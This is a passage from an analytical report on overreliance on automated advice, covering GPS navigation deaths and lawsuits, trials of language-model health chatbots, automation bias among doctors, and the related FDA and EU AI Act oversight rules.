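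Drivers who took the small road acted reasonably, since roads do close and they couldn't see far enough along the A9 to check. But each driver who followed the advice made the advice worse for the others. Collision-avoidance advice, by contrast, gets better when others follow it, because a pilot's instruction to climb is good mainly if the other pilot obeys the instruction to descend.

### The "Death by GPS" study

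The most systematic evidence on dangerous directions comes from Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. They asked several police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany, and concluded that nobody kept an authoritative record of such incidents. So they used news reports, as public health researchers have done to study rare events such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

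The researchers searched a news database for English-language articles published since 2010, refining their keywords as they went, and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event left 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified the incidents by seriousness, type, technological cause and other features. They both classified the same 40 articles to check that they agreed, found that they mostly did, and divided up the rest.

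| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Crash involving only one vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

In 28% of the incidents, people died, 52 people in all. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to following bad directions. In 21 of the deadly incidents, nearly half, the device had distracted the driver, and its directions may have been good. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

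The researchers could identify a technological cause in about 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of these, the map had missing or incorrect information about a road, most often its width or surface (30 incidents) or the height of a bridge over it (17). Only five involved a missing or incorrect geographic object, such as the road itself. The 64 incidents make up only 41% of all 158 and include many in which nobody died, although Lit Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* reports that incorrect or missing data caused "more than half of all deadly events".

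Another 18 incidents involved a problem with the spoken directions or the map display. Some devices gave too many instructions, but in many of these incidents the directions were too simple for a complicated place. One woman was told to "take the first left turn" at a roundabout. The first left was a motorway exit ramp, and the first legal left came after it. She drove onto the ramp against the traffic and died. Like the pilots who misunderstood "adjust vertical speed", she seems to have been trying to comply.

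Sometimes the device's display also makes the mistake harder to notice. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so the software moves the car's position on the screen to the nearest road. In three incidents, people drove along railway tracks beside a road, and Lin and colleagues think the software probably showed them on the road. All three happened in the evening, when it was harder to see the mistake out of the window.

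Among incidents where the researchers could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved visitors. They conclude that visitors are at substantially greater risk, but this doesn't follow, because people use navigation devices more in places they don't know. If visitors made 78% of all guided journeys, their risk per journey would be the same as locals'. It is still plausible that visitors are worse at catching errors. The driver who ended up in the swamp said, "I don’t know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

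### A collapsed bridge in North Carolina

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, as he drove home from his daughter's ninth birthday party. His family sued Google for negligence in September 2023 (Fortune, 2023, carrying an Associated Press report). Most of the detail comes from the lawsuit, so it is one side's account.

The party was at a house Paxson hadn't visited before, about ten minutes from home. He left at around 11 pm, in the rain. The family believes he looked up the way home on Google Maps, which directed him to a bridge over Snow Creek that had collapsed in 2013. The Jeep fell about 20 feet.

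If the family is right about the app, the map's error is clear and hard to excuse. Gilbert (2023) reports in *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* that, according to the lawsuit, a resident told Google about the bridge twice in 2020 through the app's "Suggest An Edit" feature. Google replied by email that the report was in review, but the family says nothing happened. The local station WCNC Charlotte examined screenshots in which MapQuest, a rival service, showed a gap in the road and Google Maps didn't. The screenshots seem to date from after the crash, so MapQuest may not have shown the gap in time either. According to Hiru News, Google Maps kept showing the bridge as usable until the week of the lawsuit, almost a year after Paxson died.

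A barrier would have stopped the driver whatever route his phone showed. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a business-law newsletter, describes the bridge as unmarked and unbarricaded. The State Patrol said that no local or state body maintained it, and the original developer's company had dissolved. The family is therefore also suing two companies and a businessman, claiming that they owned or controlled the bridge and the surrounding land.

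The road was unlit, and a gap in a road is hard to see at night because it doesn't reflect headlights. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 54 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, and 32 metres from 25. Paxson's speed might therefore have made a difference, but even a careful driver might not have recognised the gap soon enough to stop.

If Paxson was using the app, his death is a case of overreliance in the sense used here, because he followed wrong advice. It is much harder to call it overtrust, because Google Maps is right about the vast majority of bridges, he didn't know the neighbourhood, and he had no visible sign of a problem, unlike the people in the staged fire, who could see that the guide robot was leading them towards a dark, blocked room.

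### Is the map provider liable?

The case, *Alicia Paxson v. Google LLC*, is in the Superior Court of Wake County. Top Class Actions reports that Paxson accuses the defendants of negligence, gross negligence and wilful conduct, and seeks punitive damages from all of them.

The family first has to show that Google owed Paxson a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to keep its directions safe. The resident's two reports should help, because they make it harder for Google to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. If nobody had told Google about the bridge, it would have a good defence, since a company can't check every bridge in the world each week.

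McGraw Hill also raises contributory negligence. In North Carolina, someone whose own carelessness contributed to an accident generally can't recover anything for another party's ordinary negligence, even if the other party was mostly to blame. If Google could show that Paxson was driving too fast for the conditions, it might win despite the error in its map. This defence is weaker against a claim of gross negligence, which may be one reason the family alleges it.

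Google's spokesman offered the company's sympathies and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. No verdict or settlement seems to have been publicly reported as of October 2026, so the case hasn't yet established whether a map provider is liable for directions like these.

### How often do drivers refuse?

We can't tell from news reports how often drivers follow wrong directions. Suppose a device directs 1,000 drivers onto a flooded track and one gets stuck. A newspaper would report the same story whether ten drivers followed the directions and the rest refused, or all 1,000 followed them and 999 managed to turn round. Drivers would have overrelied on the device 1% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

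The family alleges that Google Maps had been directing drivers to the collapsed bridge in Hickory for years. Some drivers presumably knew about the collapse or saw it in time, but nobody counted them.

Newspapers also choose which incidents to report. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fatal incidents may be overrepresented, which would make the 28% figure too high. But when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that the device was involved, so some deaths will be missing from the collection. The researchers don't know the net effect of these biases or what share of all incidents they found. Five English-speaking countries supplied 97% of their articles.

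Journalists' choices could also distort the comparison with ordinary accidents. In the news collection, 57% of crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative American sample. Navigation devices may well cause unusual crashes, but reporters are also more likely to mention the device when a lorry gets wedged under a bridge than when two cars collide at a junction.

People can agree on what happened in a crash and still disagree about its cause. Asianet News' *ಬೆಂಗಳೂರು:ಗೂಗಲ್ ಮ್ಯಾಪ್ ಅವಾಂತರ* reports on a lorry carrying iron through Bengaluru at about 1.30 am on a route from Google Maps. The lorry ran out of control on a slope and hit a parked car, killing a 23-year-old cab driver who was asleep inside. Police arrested the lorry driver. The article attributes the crash to a combination of the route, the slope and the overloaded lorry, so a researcher who had to record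 one cause could defend any of several answers.

Map providers could measure how often drivers follow directions much better, because their software can compare the recommended route with the route the phone took. The closest public data comes from a Google test in ten cities. *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, reports that Google sent some drivers on slower routes and congestion improved. If the new routes were responsible, a fair number of drivers must have followed them. But that doesn't give a compliance rate, and a slower street is far less dangerous than a missing bridge. The advice may not even have been wrong, since it was worse for the drivers who took it but better for the city.

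### Fixing the map or warning the driver

Google's known responses to these incidents were mostly corrections made afterward, such as removing the false closure on the A9. Lin and colleagues want providers to prevent more such incidents by leaving a road off the map until its surface and clearance height are known. They also suggest taking the weather and the type of vehicle into account, so that the software doesn't send an ordinary car down a dirt road after heavy rain. Finally, they want devices to explain what an option involves. A Canadian couple who chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada got stranded on a little-maintained road, and the husband died.

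In his later dissertation, Lin designed solutions to the most prominent technological causes. It is unclear how many of these ideas providers have adopted. Kurir notes that Google says its navigation isn't intended for oversized vehicles, which leaves their drivers to check the route themselves.

Providers could also act faster on reports from users, but some reports will be false, and a false closure can cause problems, as it did on the A9. How much evidence a provider should require before closing a road on the map depends on the road. If ten drivers a day use a small bridge and the detour takes three extra minutes, closing it for a week while somebody checks adds three and a half hours of driving in total. That is a small delay to accept even if most reports of collapsed bridges are false. Closing a trunk road on one unverified report would cause much more delay, but so many people use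 a trunk road that a provider should be able to check the report within minutes.

Telling drivers to pay attention is cheaper, and devices already do this at startup. Lin and colleagues consider these general warnings ineffective. This fits the experiment where telling people to be cautious about an AI's advice barely reduced overreliance. A message that the next road is unpaved, or that someone has reported a bridge down, would give the driver something to check.

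Another research team favours giving drivers more personal responsibility, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the SNSF, Switzerland's national research funder. In one of the article's examples, cars and delivery vans keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail in Herisau that is closed to vehicles, because their drivers follow the device instead of the signs. It seems fair to expect those drivers to read a sign, but this would not have helped Paxson, who had no sign to read, or the drivers in Scotland, who couldn't see whether the road ahead was closed.

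## Language-model health advice to patients and doctors

A chatbot that gives health advice has to rely on what the patient types, unlike a navigation device, which locates the car by satellite. The patient may not know which symptoms matter, so the advice can go wrong before anyone decides whether to follow it.

Health chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers. Researchers have found that users rely on them both too little and too much. Members of the public discarded much of the right advice chatbots gave them, while doctors with training in AI did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. US and EU law both put some of the burden of catching wrong advice on the professionals who receive it.

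### Ten illnesses and three chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people judge how ill they are. Most of the team were at the University of Oxford. They posted a first version in April 2025 and published the final one in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action: looking after themselves at home, making a routine GP appointment, getting urgent primary care, going to A&E or calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had drawn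 up lists of the conditions worth considering.

Three groups each used a chatbot that ran on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

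| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models did much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of its answers named one.

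The trial shows that the chatbots were no better than the free sources people already used, and worse for working out what the illness might be. The control group had help from those sources, so the trial doesn't show that people would have done better with no help than with a chatbot.

Given the full scenario, the models recommended the right course of action only 56% of the time on average. Participants were right 43% of the time, so someone who gave the model every detail and followed its recommendation would have improved their accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

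### Where the right answers went

On average across the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of answers to the full scenarios, 69% of conversations with participants, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. The larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when participants gave their final answers.

The drop from 95% to 69% may partly reflect differences in the questions asked. The researchers asked the models outright to name conditions, while some participants asked narrow questions such as whether stress could be the cause. Participants also left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad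 it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

Two other participants described a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign. The other description was still alarming enough that the reply should have included a question about how the headache began.

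When the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, it usually mentioned wrong ones too. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given a right answer about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than the random accepter in the first section's table.

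The researchers counted an answer as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People who copied down all of the chatbot's suggestions would therefore have been right in about 69% of cases, far more often than the participants were. The participants' low score partly reflects their attempts to choose among the suggestions. Patients do have to choose if the suggestions call for different actions, but this scoring rule doesn't measure whether they can, because it rewards copying the whole list.

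Some participants judged the advice by how it sounded. One explained a choice by writing, "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method and held back some of the symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions later. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although their own answers had been no better than the control group's.

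Developers could easily miss these problems because they often test medical models on exam questions or with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, that model named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. Its results on each scenario showed no relationship to the human participants' results.

Llama 3, one of the 2024 models in the trial, named a relevant condition 99% of the time when given the full scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Current models have more medical knowledge, but to prevent those failures, they would have to be better at asking questions and at making clear which of their suggestions matter.

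### Emergencies that a chatbot said could wait

ChatGPT Health, a newer tool for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, has also given dangerous advice. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai, the New York institution where they work, called the test the tool's first independent safety evaluation (*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

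The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios and collected 16 recommendations from ChatGPT Health for each, 960 in total. In the emergencies, 52% of its recommendations were not urgent enough. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that ChatGPT Health advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The tool did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

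The tool also made the opposite mistake, sending about 65% of people with non-urgent problems to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The medical reference service epocrates gives error rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies in *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). These look like the shares the tool got right, since they equal 100% minus 65% and 100% minus 52%.

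Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of one to about 57%. Patients often play down their symptoms, especially if they hope to hear that nothing is wrong. The tool was also inconsistent about showing crisis-help messages to people who described suicidal thoughts.

The tool's explanations sometimes contradicted its advice. In a case of early respiratory failure, it described the danger and then advised the patient to wait. A reader would have had to read the explanation carefully to catch this mistake.

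Nobody acted on these recommendations, so the 52% measures how often the advice was wrong, not how often people would have accepted it. Some patients would feel so ill that they went to hospital anyway. Nor can the 52% be multiplied by an acceptance rate from the Oxford trial, since the chatbots and tasks were different. But participants in that trial tended to underestimate how serious their condition was, with or without a chatbot, so many people would already be inclined to agree with advice to wait.

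We can estimate how much reassurance such advice should give. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who consult the tool have an emergency, and that it never sends anyone else to the emergency department. If it misses 52% of emergencies, it will send 24 people to hospital and tell 976 that they can wait. Of those 976, 26 will have an emergency. Being told to wait has reduced a person's risk only from 5% to 2.7%. (Ramaswamy and colleagues may have included more subtle emergencies than people usually have, in which case the advice is more reassuring than this.)

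Patients should therefore be more willing to follow the tool's advice to go to hospital than its advice to wait. An unnecessary trip usually wastes some hours and perhaps some money, but waiting when they need care could be fatal.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors should find it easier than patients to judge a chatbot's advice, because they know which symptoms matter and can check a suggested diagnosis against the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

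*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes an experiment with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group got suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for some of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

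If the doctors had ignored ChatGPT, both groups would have scored about the same, so the gap in scores shows that its advice influenced them. But it doesn't show that bad advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone, because the other group received good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what people had achieved without AI advice.

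The AI course didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice, but it may have helped. The trial couldn't test this because every doctor in it had taken the course.

Researchers have measured the effect of experience more directly, though with mammograms and a pretend AI instead of a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

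| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups hardly differed in how often they rejected right suggestions, so experience made radiologists better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of the machine. But even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

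The radiologists did far worse than the nurses and doctors on the labour ward, who rejected 87% of the robot's bad advice. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and a wrong rating of a mammogram can look plausible, whereas much of the robot's bad advice was absurd. The review of AI and professional training likewise reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. However, 27 radiologists is a small sample, and a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long.

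Doctors also fail to use correct advice, as the public did in the Oxford trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The doctors must often have had a better answer available than the one they gave. Warning doctors to be more sceptical could therefore do harm as well as good.

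Some evidence suggests that doctors at work don't simply copy a chatbot's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting its assessments directly. But if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached anyway, the notes would look much the same whether the doctors copied it or ignored it. The comparison also can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

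### Checking the advice with other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which one remedy worked. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in AI each assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors.

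The remedy combined a note stating how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score and traffic light showed how accurate three other language models, from different families, judged the recommendation to be. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

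The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because it changes from case to case and so can help a doctor identify bad recommendations, which a single figure for ChatGPT's accuracy can't do. The trial can't confirm this because doctors saw either both cues or neither.

The experiment may overstate how well a traffic light would work in practice. Its errors were deliberate, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. But language models learn from much the same text, so other models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by accident. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If the other models object to nine of its mistakes, one will get a green light. If they share half of its mistakes and object to the rest, five will. About 95% of the recommendations with a green light would still be right, so doctors might reasonably stop checking them and miss the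 five that are wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the machine's, so that the advice can't influence their first impression and any disagreement is obvious. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a teaching exercise in which 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Their accuracy rose, so committing to a judgement didn't stop the students from using help. But no group saw the chatbot's advice first, so the exercise can't show whether committing made any difference.

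In the drone experiment, people deferred to the machine even after committing to their own answer, but they had no way to check which was right. A doctor who notices a disagreement can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. Committing to a judgment before seeing the advice therefore seems most promising where such checks are available, because doctors can then see when they need to check.

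It won't help if the doctor and the chatbot make the same mistake, since there will be no disagreement to notice. It also takes time, and busy doctors use chatbots partly to save time.

### Can the doctor review the basis?

US law depends heavily on whether a professional can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

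Software must meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

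A product that rates mammograms fails the first criterion, even if it explains its ratings well. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results could meet all four. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information.

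Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review its advice independently. The FDA warns that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the machine didn't prompt them. Under the guidance, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid regulation, but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Software can still give urgent advice, but it stays under the FDA's oversight so that somebody other than the hurried doctor can examine it.

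This division of labour is sensible and would also suit guide robots and collision-avoidance systems, whose users can't review the basis for the advice either.

However, the guidance doesn't define when a decision is time-critical. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 version left the same uncertainty. That version dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion, but the firm considers the overall approach unchanged. Doctors can also lack time for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. If a program is wrong once in 50 cases and an independent review takes three minutes, a doctor who reviews every case will spend two and a half hours, on average, for each error. Even if none of these decisions is urgent, few clinics have that much time to spare.

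To review a recommendation, a doctor needs to know what it was based on. A program that applies a published guideline can show which rule it used, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't match its recommendation, as ChatGPT Health's contradictory answers show. A doctor may therefore find nothing wrong with the explanation and still receive bad advice. According to the review of AI and professional training, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

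The exemption also covers only advice to professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, but the FDA has other policies of not enforcing the rules for some of it. Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for including so little about consumer tools. Patients and carers, who are least able to check the advice, therefore can't tell from this guidance how much protection they have.

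### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

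These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for triaging emergency patients. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, which generally include medical devices.

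A right to disregard advice is worth having because it might reassure medical staff who worry about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which should help.

The right to reject advice doesn't give people the ability to recognise when it is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT, and some never consulted it, yet the planted errors still lowered their group's scores. The radiologists were also free to enter any rating. Awareness of automation bias seems to help little by itself, judging by the doctors with 20 hours of AI training and the people whom Peters and Scharlau told to be cautious.

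People were better at rejecting wrong advice when they had something to compare it with, as the labour-ward staff, the experienced radiologists and the doctors with the traffic light did. Article 14 leaves room for measures like these because it requires effective oversight, not just permission to intervene. A provider could nominally comply by adding a warning about automation bias and an "override" button, but that would probably change very little.

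Regulators could instead ask for evidence that overseers catch errors. A provider would test typical users on cases where some recommendations were wrong, then report how much wrong advice the users accepted and how much right advice they rejected. The FDA's guidance comes close to this when it says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review a recommendation.

None of this would help a patient alone with a chatbot much. Article 14 concerns people whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system, and patients are already free to ignore a chatbot's advice. In the Oxford trial, that freedom didn't help participants pick out the right suggestions. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with real users before release, which would at least show how often users fail to pick out the right suggestions.
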